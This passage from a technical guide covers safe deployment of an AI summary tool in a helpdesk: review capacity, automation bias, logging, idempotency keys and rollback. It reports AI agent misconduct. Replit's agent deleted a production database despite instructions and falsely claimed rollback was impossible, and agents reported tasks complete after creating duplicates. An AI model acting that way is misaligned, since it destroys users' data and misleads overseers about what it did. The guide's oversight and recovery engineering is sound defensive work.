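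3. **If the fault affects the model or the prompt on every ticket, don't rely on filtering.** The threshold came from summaries made before the fault. Link to the source until someone has checked new ones.
4. **If the gap could reverse the meaning of the rest, link to the source and leave the affected section out.** This covers payments, promises, deadlines and cancellations. In the refund example, the tool would drop the sentence about the approval as well and link to the work notes.
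5. **If the source is short or little of the summary remains, link to the source.** Staff can read three messages about as quickly as a partial summary of them. A team might require at least one complete section beyond the copied facts.
6. **Otherwise, post the partial summary,** with each gap visible in the text and a link to any source that staff can open themselves.

For the ticket with the missing phone transcript, the tool would post the description of the problem, leave out the section on promises and link to the call recording. Staff who need to know about promises can listen to the call, and everyone else can use the rest straight away.

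When the tool posts nothing, it should still save a status and a reason. Otherwise staff can't tell a skipped ticket from one still in the queue, and they may wait for a summary that isn't coming.

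## Whether marking output for human review works

A partial summary lists what is missing, but the claims it includes may still be wrong. Many teams therefore queue output for human review. How much this helps depends on how many reviewers are available and how many errors they notice.

### Holding, marking or sampling

The support tool could hold each draft until somebody approves it, post it at once with a mark such as "AI summary, not yet checked", or post every draft unmarked while someone reads a sample.

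| Design | Who sees an error | For how long | If nobody reviews the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The reviewer, then everyone if the reviewer approves it | Only during the review, if the reviewer catches it | The draft expires without being posted |
| Mark | Everyone who opens the ticket | Until someone reviews and corrects it | The mark stays, or the tool withdraws the text |
| Sample | Everyone who opens the ticket | Until someone happens to notice | The text stays, with no mark |

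A draft held for review needs a deadline. The tool might alert a supervisor after an hour and discard an unread summary after a day. If the draft is an email, a customer is waiting, so the tool should instead pass the conversation to a member of staff. A missed deadline should not count as approval in either case. Anthropic applies the same principle to Claude Code's unattended runs, which by default refuse any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance.

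When a summary is posted with a mark for review, staff see it immediately, along with any error in it. The error remains until someone reviews the summary and acts on it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If nobody reviews a marked summary within a day, the tool can hide it and link to the source. Hiding every unreviewed summary would remove far more good ones than bad ones, so the team might withdraw only those that failed a specific check.

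Sampling needs the fewest people. It can trigger a stop, but it leaves errors outside the sample in place. It can also help a team decide whether the rest is safe to leave unread. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the standard rule that showing an error rate below *q* with 95% confidence takes about 3/*q* checks without a single error. For a rate below 1%, that means 299 error-free summaries, or about ten hours of reading at two minutes each, and a new model would require a new sample.

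A team can combine the designs by holding emails, marking the summaries that an automatic check has flagged and sampling the rest.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a review takes two minutes, including opening the ticket and correcting the text. At 40 posts a minute, reviewing every post would take 80 people. If an automatic check flags 10% of posts, reviewing only those would take eight.

Eight people can only just keep up with the flags. With six, the queue grows by one item a minute. After an eight-hour shift it holds 480 items, and a new one waits two hours and 40 minutes. Flags also increase when the tool goes wrong. If the check catches half of the seriously wrong summaries and its false alarm rate stays the same, the supplier's update raises the number of flags from four a minute to about 6.3. Handling them would take 13 people, and eight would fall behind by about 135 items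 an hour.

Two minutes may be too low an estimate. *For the record*, a review of tools that write clinical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that speed, reviewing the flagged tenth would take 18 people. Errors can add to the work, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors.

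A tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its output and the other 29.6%. At the support tool's volume, the first would need 32 reviewers and the second 24.

Lijo offers a way to decide whether checking is worth the time. His model treats it as a search in which finding an error takes κ minutes on average, so the chance of finding one within *V* minutes is:

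P(found) = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

If κ is two minutes, a two-minute review finds 63% of errors. A four-minute review finds 86%, but needs twice the staff. Checking pays only if:

*q* × (*c* − *R*) > κ

Here *q* is the share of drafts with an error, *c* is the minutes lost later if an error gets through, and *R* is the minutes needed to fix it during review. At the normal 1% error rate, reading every summary saves time only if an error that gets through takes over 200 minutes more to deal with than one fixed during review. Under the assumptions above, about 5% of flagged summaries are seriously wrong, so the threshold for reading only those drops to 40 minutes. Review isn't worth the time if the error is a wrong root cause that a colleague can correct in five minutes, but it might be if the error is an email that promises a refund.

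### Whether reviewers catch the errors

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation in npj Digital Medicine in which 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) treated as a stomach virus.

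In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so others must have changed the text and still left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the facts. In a survey afterwards, 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

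More than a fifth of the drafts in that simulation were faulty. The researchers suggest that the physicians grew less alert because most drafts were fine. The support tool's normal output has one serious error in every 100 summaries, which take more than three hours to read, so a reviewer could find it even harder to stay alert.

All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show whether they would have done better without them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that isolated the effect of wrong advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted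 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores also include the three cases with correct advice, so the effect on the other three was probably larger.

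Experience seems to help only partly. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Reviewers do much better at some tasks. *For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed speech-recognition notes. A misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly, whereas an AI-written reply about a stomach virus reads well even though it omits important information.

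Clinicians also seem to accept fewer AI drafts in daily work than in simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts and that nearly all drafts needed edits. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The AI also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, which gave staff more to read. These figures suggest that clinicians reject many drafts, but they don't measure whether the drafts clinicians send are correct.

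#### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents often have to approve individual commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no real systems to protect, so developers at work may be more careful.

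Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the approval request gave too little information in 31, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

Reviewers may also check less because they expect few errors. Lijo tested this by having an AI model check short briefs with nine figures each. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. People may respond differently, but the support team's reviewers would face a similar problem after the supplier's update because they would still expect 1% of summaries to be wrong.

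#### How many errors remain

Approval therefore doesn't make a draft safe. If *f* is the share of errors that reach a reviewer and *r* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, then:

errors remaining = all errors × (1 − *f* × *r*)

After the supplier's update, the tool produces 360 seriously wrong summaries an hour. If 80 people check every draft and catch a third of the errors, as the physicians did, 240 still get through. If reviewers see only flagged drafts, the flags cover half of the errors, and reviewers still catch a third of those, 300 get through. With the same flags, 202 would get through even if reviewers caught 88% of the errors they saw, which is roughly the improvement in the speech recognition notes.

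Better flags would help, but models also miss errors. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Using several models may therefore catch more errors, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and each false alarm takes up a person's time.

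### Ways to improve review

Researchers have tested three remedies with people: showing sources, pointing to doubtful passages and requiring an active decision. Two others, planting errors to measure how well reviewers catch them and limiting the review queue, are still proposals for reviewing AI output, though evidence from other fields or indirect evidence supports them.

**AI output can show the source beside each claim.** *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without sources and found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, according to the summary in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026). In *PaperTrail*'s own study, 26 NASA researchers edited AI drafts, once with ordinary source links and once with evidence matched to each claim. Matched evidence lowered their trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point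 scale, but they kept about as much of the AI's text and found this version harder to use. The study measured how much they changed, not how many errors they fixed, so it is still unclear whether matched evidence helps reviewers catch errors.

A flag is more useful when it points to the specific doubt, because a link to a ticket with 12 messages still leaves the reviewer to find the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Some saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the rating and the note together, so their separate effects are unknown.

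Marking individual words worked less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs AI answers to hard medical questions. Highlighting words to which the model had assigned a low probability raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% without improving accuracy. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text, and that a model can be most consistent when it repeats a false claim. The support tool's check against the billing system could instead give reviewers a specific warning, such as "refund promised, but none recorded".

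In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI writing plans and drafts, some of which contained a planted error. Some people first had to identify the plan's assumptions, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and others answered no questions. People asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people asked about a changed step, but neither group differed reliably from those asked nothing. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people, the group asked about assumptions was less accurate than the group asked nothing. Adding a compulsory question to every summary therefore has little support so far.

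**Planting known errors** among the drafts is one way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose this for people who review AI agents' work, and say nobody has published such a test of the reviewers behind AI monitors. US airport security already projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The support team could add faulty drafts to the held queue, provided the tool blocks them from posting even if someone approves them. A precise estimate would take time, because a reviewer who catches 20 of 30 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Reviewers who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual.

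One way to limit the review queue, suggested in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), is to block dangerous actions by rule, approve low-risk ones automatically and send only the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that approval requests could show whether the action is recoverable and require extra confirmation if it isn't. One programmer interviewed for that study refused several requests, but the agent then tried another route, so the support tool shouldn't keep resubmitting reworded versions of a rejected draft.

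The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that reviewers would give each request more attention if there were fewer of them, though nobody varied the number of requests to test this. Eight reviewers can handle 240 tickets an hour. For any tickets beyond that, the tool can post only a link to the source, so that reviewers don't have to rush.

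## Making each write traceable and safe to repeat

Some wrong summaries will get past any review, so the team needs to be able to find and undo them later. That depends on what the tool recorded when it wrote them. The same records help when a request times out and it's unclear whether the write took effect.

### What to save with each write

In the invented support tool, a complete log entry for one ticket summary might look like this:

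```json
{
  "run": "run-90417",
  "ticket": 48213,
  "provenance": {
    "trigger": "ticket closed 2026-11-03T14:02:07Z",
    "generated_at": "2026-11-03T14:02:15Z",
    "model_requested": "supplier-large",
    "model_returned": "supplier-large-2026-10-20",
    "prompt_version": "summary-31",
    "sources": {"messages": 12, "work_notes": 3, "hash": "9c1e04ab"}
  },
  "writes": [
    {
      "kind": "post",
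      "key": "48213-closure1-post",
      "before": null,
      "after": "Customer's parcel was late. A billing error held up the order.",
      "version_before": "2026-11-03T14:02:07Z",
      "attempts": [
        {"sent": "2026-11-03T14:07:10Z", "result": "timeout"},
        {"sent": "2026-11-03T14:07:42Z", "result": "confirmed"}
      ],
      "returned_id": "note-881204",
      "undo": "hide note-881204"
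    },
    {
      "kind": "root_cause",
      "key": "48213-closure1-root_cause",
      "before": "delivery delay",
      "after": "billing error",
      "version_before": "2026-11-03T14:07:42Z",
      "attempts": [
        {"sent": "2026-11-03T14:07:44Z", "result": "confirmed"}
      ],
      "returned_id": "change-1274",
      "undo": "restore 'delivery delay'"
    }
  ]
}
```

The provenance record stores the model name the tool requested and the name the provider returned. Since a provider can change a model without renaming it, the record also includes the time of generation.

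For the source data, the entry stores a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. The team can use it to check whether a customer's messages have changed since the model read them, without keeping a second copy.

Attaching some of this information to the write itself helps in case the tool's own database is unavailable. Zendesk, a helpdesk company, lets a program add up to one kilobyte of its own data to the history entry for a ticket update, which is enough for a run ID and a model version (Zendesk's *Creating and updating tickets*). GitHub's system for running AI agents adds a visible footer to what they post, which names the workflow and links to the run (GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, 2026).

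The before-image of the root cause field is "delivery delay". The tool has to read it just before the write, because staff may edit the ticket while the summary waits in the queue. Even then, someone could edit the ticket between the read and the write. Zendesk gives the example of two programs that both read the tags "red" and "blue". One adds "green" and saves, then the other adds "yellow" and saves, and "green" is lost.

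A version number prevents this. It can be a counter or, as in this log entry, the time of the record's last update. With each write, the tool sends the version number it read, and the helpdesk rejects the write if the ticket has changed since. Zendesk offers this check as an option.

The helpdesk may also keep its own before-images. Zendesk's *Ticket Audit events reference* shows that a ticket's history stores the old and new values of each changed field. The team would still need the run ID to separate the tool's changes from staff's.

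The receiving system assigns the returned ID when it accepts the write, so it is the only identifier the tool can't save in advance. Without that ID, the team would have to search for the summary by its text, which staff may have edited.

The "undo" line records how to reverse or compensate for the write. For an email, this would be a correction notice. If the write can't be reversed or compensated for, the entry should include that fact, ideally before the write goes out. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools. The system raises an action's risk level when the action has no undo path. If the risk is too high, it holds the action until somebody approves it.

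The undo action for the post is a soft delete, which marks the note as hidden but keeps its text in the database. The team can restore a note it hid by mistake and can still see what staff read. A program can also repeat the action safely, because hiding an already hidden note changes nothing.

Helpdesks differ in what they can hide. On Zendesk, a program can make a public comment private, which hides it from the customer but not from staff. To hide internal summaries from staff too, the support team would need to keep them somewhere else, such as a separate panel. If the tool has posted one customer's personal data on another's ticket, the team will have to erase the data, so soft deletion is not enough.

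### Staging writes in an outbox

The tool posts a summary in one system and saves its log entry in another, and it can crash between the two steps. If it posts first, it may leave a summary that nobody can trace, and if it saves first, the log may describe a post that never happened. AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern* recommends storing pending writes in an outbox, which is a table in the tool's own database, and having a separate worker send them.

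In the support tool, it could work like this:

1. When a summary passes its checks, the tool saves the provenance record and one pending row for each write. It does this in a single transaction, so the database saves either all of them or none.
2. The worker takes the oldest pending row for a ticket and checks the write switch.
3. It reads the ticket, saves the before-image and version number in the row, and marks the row "sending".
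4. It sends the write with an idempotency key.
5. If the helpdesk accepts the write, the worker saves the returned ID and marks the row "confirmed". If the helpdesk clearly refuses it, the row becomes "refused". If the request times out, the row becomes "unknown".
6. After a crash, the worker treats every row still marked "sending" as "unknown".

The 200 queued summaries in the earlier examples would be rows in this table. After a stop, the team can search them by model version and decide which to release. The system should also send writes in order, so that if someone reopens a ticket and closes it again, the older summary doesn't arrive after the newer one.

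GitHub uses a similar design for coding agents. According to *Under the hood* (2026), an agent can read but can only stage its writes. After it exits, ordinary code drops any operation that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. A separate job then carries out the remaining operations.

These limits apply to each run separately. The support tool starts a new run for every ticket, so a limit of one summary per run wouldn't help if a bug kept closing and reopening the same ticket. The tool would also need a limit per ticket or per hour. GitHub also acknowledges that plausible but inappropriate content can get through within the limits. A false root cause would get through this way.

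An outbox lets the team give the write credential only to the worker, so the code that calls the model can't post directly or leak the credential. GitHub requires each job to have only the permissions it needs, so a job that creates issues can't change pull requests. The support tool's worker needs permission to add notes and set one field, but not to delete tickets. A separate worker with its own credential can send emails. The tool should also have its own helpdesk account, so the helpdesk lists the tool as the author of its posts.

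An outbox doesn't prevent duplicates. Richardson (2025) points out in *Pattern: Transactional outbox* that the worker may crash after sending a message but before recording that it did. When it restarts, it sends the message again.

### When a request times out

If the worker sends a summary to the helpdesk and gets no reply, the request may never have arrived, the reply may have been lost after the helpdesk posted the summary, or the helpdesk may still be processing the request.

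A system can easily carry out a write at most once, by never retrying, or at least once, by retrying until the receiver confirms it. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* notes that carrying it out exactly once is harder. The obvious approach is to check the ticket before retrying.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well AI agents manage this. The Microsoft study covered 25,930 episodes and nine models, using a sandbox named Limbo with six simulated services, including a ticket system, email and billing. In a typical task, an agent was told to open an incident ticket, comment on it and email the engineer on call, and to do everything exactly once. The sandbox introduced faults and kept a ledger of what actually happened.

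The table shows how often a duplicate resulted from each of four faults, for six frontier models and two weaker ones:

| What happened | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The write took effect, but the reply went missing | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The write took effect, but the service reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| The write was still in progress | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
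| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

In the first case, frontier models nearly always checked before retrying and found that the write had completed. In the third case, checking misled them. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had to publish a release announcement on a simulated LinkedIn. The request timed out, and the model checked the list of recent posts, found nothing and published again. The first post appeared 90 seconds after the original request. In the fourth case, nothing looked wrong, so the agent had no reason to check.

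A short wait before resending didn't prevent duplicates. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a write still in progress created a duplicate. Nearly all were using services where new records take a few minutes to show up. These agents counted that delay from the timeout, but it starts only when the write takes effect, and they couldn't know when that would be.

Frontier models duplicated only 13% of writes on a service where they couldn't look up whether a write had succeeded, compared with 28% or more of other writes that lacked idempotency keys. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator. If a helpdesk's search is slow to show new posts, an agent shouldn't retry just because the search finds nothing.

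In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The support tool should therefore take a write's status from the helpdesk's reply rather than the agent's report, and show staff "unknown" if no reply arrives.

These percentages apply only when a fault occurs, and Limbo caused faults on purpose. The agents created no duplicates when there was no fault. If one request in 1,000 timed out, the support tool would have about 58 posts a day whose outcome was uncertain.

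### What checking and keys can guarantee

The support tool's worker is ordinary code, so the models' error rates don't apply to it. However, two mathematical results from the same study hold for any sender, including the worker.

The first concerns checking before a retry. Suppose a request to post a summary times out at time *t*₀, and the helpdesk doesn't support idempotency keys. In one possible world, the request never takes effect. In the other, it takes effect after a delay δ. A lookup may take up to λ to show a new post. Consider any method that relies only on what the tool can observe, and that always gets the summary posted within time *T* in the first world. In the second world, this method will create a duplicate whenever:

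δ > *T* + λ

In the first world, the summary appears only if the tool sends it again, so the method must resend it by *t*₀ + *T*. In the second world, the original request hasn't taken effect by then, and every lookup gives the same answer as in the first, so the method resends the summary there too. The original request then takes effect, and the ticket has two summaries.

A better model can't avoid this, because the two cases look identical when it has to decide. The tool can ask a person and risk leaving the summary unposted. If the helpdesk guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ, the tool can instead wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and then check whether the summary was posted, but few services publish such a limit.

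Li also found that when every delayed write took 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking got the right result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour worked in only 84% of episodes, and an episode took about 50 minutes on average. When every write had a key, attached automatically by the program, 94% of episodes succeeded under the same delays, taking a minute and a half on average.

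The second result explains why keys do better. Suppose the receiver carries out at most one write per key and answers any repeat with the original result. If the sender keeps resending the write with the same key until it gets a confirmation, the write takes effect exactly once. Resending ensures that it happens at least once, and the shared key stops a delayed copy or a retry from repeating it.

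In Limbo, only billing and one of the social platforms originally accepted keys. When Li made every service accept them, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4% for the four models tested. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes. They resent a delayed write with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

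### When the receiving system ignores keys

An idempotency key works only if the receiver stores it with the result and looks it up before acting on a new request. A helpdesk that ignores keys will treat a retry as a new post.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models recover when a write takes effect but the reply goes missing. The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 tasks such as renewing a subscription. It ran each task in pairs, once normally and once with the reply missing. The models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they could do a task normally, they recovered from the missing reply 46.7% of the time. With naive retry, which resends after any error, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate.

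That is far worse than the 0.5% in Limbo for the same kind of fault. Model size is probably not the main reason, because two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered only 21.5% of the time with naive retry, which resends the write without checking first. Li found a similar effect when client software retried automatically, with the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once falling from 72% to 50%. A team should check whether its client software retries by default, and turn this off for writes without a key.

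Adding keys in UndoBench reduced duplicates only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognised them. On those three, every recovery succeeded without a duplicate. Three other tasks were safe anyway, because a repeat overwrote the same value or the service rejected a second copy. All the duplicates came from the remaining six. Sah and colleagues then made all 12 services enforce keys and tested the commercial models again. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. Most remaining failures happened because a model returned an empty or invalid reply before calling any tool.

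Keys also failed when a fault interrupted a multi-step write. On four such tasks, naive retry and keys both recovered 0% of the time. Checking first recovered 25.9% of the time, but only on one of the four tasks. A key identifies the request as a whole, so it doesn't help unless the service can also resume where it stopped. The support tool partly avoids this problem by giving the post, the field and the email separate keys. Longer tasks may need a saga, in which each step has its own compensating action.

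### Choosing and keeping a key

The key in the log entry identifies the ticket, the closure and the kind of write. If someone reopens the ticket and closes it again, the new summary gets a new key. A random key would also work if the tool saves it before the first attempt. Otherwise, the tool could generate a different key after a restart, and the helpdesk would accept the write twice. *Idempotent requests*, from the payments company Stripe, advises against putting personal data such as email addresses in keys.

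The tool also shouldn't derive the key from the summary's text. A model asked twice may word the summary differently, which would produce a second key and perhaps a second post. Stripe and Zendesk reject a repeated key if the content has changed, so the worker has to resend the text it saved.

A model shouldn't choose the key for a retry. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models that a request to create something, such as an issue or a release, had timed out, and asked them to decide what to do next. The prompt stated which key was valid, but most versions also displayed a second, invalid one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the second key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", compared with 39 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, but no model needs to make this choice, because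 ordinary code can reuse the key in the outbox.

Idempotency keys can expire while a kill switch is on, so retrying a request afterwards may duplicate the write. Zendesk's *Ticketing* states that keys for creating tickets last two hours, after which a repeated request creates a new ticket. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* gives a minimum of 24 hours. If a Zendesk request times out just before the team stops all writes for three hours, resending it afterwards with the old key may create a second ticket. Before turning writes back on, the team should look up the record for every "unknown" row whose key has expired to settle whether the write succeeded.

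Resending until the receiver confirms may not show whether the write succeeded. If Stripe returns a server error, it saves the error and returns it for every retry with the same key, even though the payment may have gone through. Stripe tells developers to look up the payment and find out what happened before trying a new key. If the error comes before Stripe starts processing, as with a rate limit, the program can retry once the cause is gone.

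### Settling each kind of write

Zendesk describes keys only for creating tickets, while the support tool adds notes to existing ones. The version check could take the place of a key. Suppose the worker sends a note with the ticket's current version, gets no reply and resends the same request with the same version:

- If the first request never arrived, the second succeeds.
- If the first took effect, the ticket has a new version, and the helpdesk refuses the second.
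- If the first is still in progress, the second succeeds, and the helpdesk refuses the first when it gets to it.

A refusal can also mean that a member of staff has edited the ticket, so the worker looks for its run ID in the ticket's history. If the ID isn't there, the worker can check that the summary is still right and send it with the new version. The old request can no longer take effect, because its version is out of date. Zendesk offers the check to protect against colliding edits, not duplicates, so a team should test this use of it. Zendesk's examples show times in whole seconds, so two updates within the same second might get past the check.

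For the support tool, this leads to a different rule for each write:

| Write | What a careless retry does | What to do after a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause field | Sets the same value again, or overwrites a correction by staff | Resend with the original version number |
| Summary post | Adds a second note | Resend with the same key, or with the original version number |
| Email | Sends a second email | Resend only if the mail service enforces keys; otherwise ask a person |

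If an email has no key, the team has to risk either sending it twice or not sending it at all. A second copy of a routine update does little harm, so the tool could resend it if nobody is available to check. If an email triggers a refund or another action, the tool should send it once and hold it for a person to check if the result is unclear.

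## Taking back content that has already been posted

Suppose the supplier in the invented example updated its model at 14:00, and the support team stopped all writes at 14:31. Summaries wait about five minutes in the queue, so the first one from the new model reached a ticket at 14:05. Over the next 26 minutes the tool posted 1,040 summaries. About 156 are seriously wrong, but nobody knows which. Staff have since edited 90 of the 1,040, and the tool emailed 400 of the summaries to customers.

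Reading all 1,040 summaries at two minutes each would take almost 35 hours. If the readers missed two thirds of the errors, as the physicians in the simulation of patient messages did, 104 of the 156 would remain. It is usually quicker and safer to treat the whole batch as suspect, withdraw as much of it as possible and generate new ones.

### Finding the batch and freezing it

The team can identify the batch from the provenance records, using the model version if the provider reported a new one and the generation time otherwise. Posting time is less reliable, because the 200 summaries posted between 14:00 and 14:05 came from the old model. If the team isn't sure when the model changed, it should choose an earlier start time, since each healthy summary it includes only has to be regenerated. Searching for the words "billing error" would miss the invented promises and pick up tickets where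 billing really was at fault.

The batch also includes the field changes and emails from the same runs, and any write whose outcome is still "unknown".

Next, the team stops other programs from using the batch. These programs might turn closed tickets into help articles, report on root causes or send automatic follow-up emails. Staff can keep working on the tickets, but each one needs a warning that its summary may be wrong.

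The team should also pause the scheduled deletion of logs and backups. Replit, a platform for building apps with AI, lets customers choose how far back they can restore a live database, from six hours to 28 days depending on the plan, according to its documentation. With a six-hour window, a team that found Friday evening's fault on Monday could no longer restore the database to a point before the fault.

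### Choosing a method

| Method | What it does | When it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole database | Returns every record to an earlier time | Most of the data is gone or damaged, and little good work followed | Erases everyone's later work |
| Selective reversal | Puts back the old value of each field the tool changed | The tool saved a before-image, and nobody has changed the field since | People have to settle the conflicts |
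| Hide | Removes the text from view but keeps it stored | Posts may be wrong and need to disappear quickly | Hides correct text too |
| Replace | Puts new text in place of the old | Staff still need a summary | The new text can also be wrong |
| Issue a correction | Tells readers what was false and what is true | Someone has read the text or acted on it | Somebody has to find the error first |

Restoring the helpdesk's database to 14:05 would remove all 1,040 summaries, but also the 90 staff edits and everything else entered since then. The 400 emails would stay in customers' inboxes, and the tool's log would still list 1,040 confirmed posts that no longer existed.

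*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 300 simulated changes that AI agents made to their own settings. A later, legitimate change followed each one, and the task was to undo the first and keep the second. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched worked all 300 times when the later change was somewhere else, but 159 times when it was in the same structure, such as a new item in the same list. Recovery programs written by a language model did worse, with 243 and 131 successes respectively, and never succeeded where restoring only the touched values had failed.

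For the support tool, this favours ordinary code that uses saved before-images. It also suggests handling lists differently from single values. If the tool added a tag to a ticket, the repair should remove only that tag, because staff may have added others.

If the tool saved no before-images, the team can restore a backup as a separate copy and look up the old values there, without changing the live database.

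### A restore that the AI agent had ruled out

A full restore makes sense when nearly everything is gone. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had told it to change nothing, but it deleted the app's database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. The app was a demo with real data in it, and it used the same database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

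The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback couldn't restore it. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post quoted in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account.

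Vanlightly describes another case from around the same time, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent lost a user's files. The agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that the command had failed, and moved the files into the folder that didn't exist. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files there. Both agents were wrong about the system's real state. A team should therefore check the actual backups before it accepts that data is lost, and keep the restore instructions in a runbook that people have practised.

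Within days, Replit announced changes, including separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint now restores the code and the development database but not the production database, so the rollback Lemkin used would no longer recover production data. Production data has a separate restore function, which replaces the live data. After using it, the customer can go back to a still earlier point but not forward again.

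### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, worked out how to take a system back in time without losing later work. They built their prototype for an email server, where a badly configured spam filter might lose messages for hours before anyone noticed. It has three steps:

1. Rewind: restore the whole system to a time before the fault.
2. Repair: fix the cause, for example by correcting the filter.
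3. Replay: carry out again everything that users did after that time, now on the repaired system.

To make replay possible, a program in front of the server records each user's request, such as "delete this message", instead of the resulting change on the disk. The repaired server can then carry out the request correctly, even if the faulty one garbled it.

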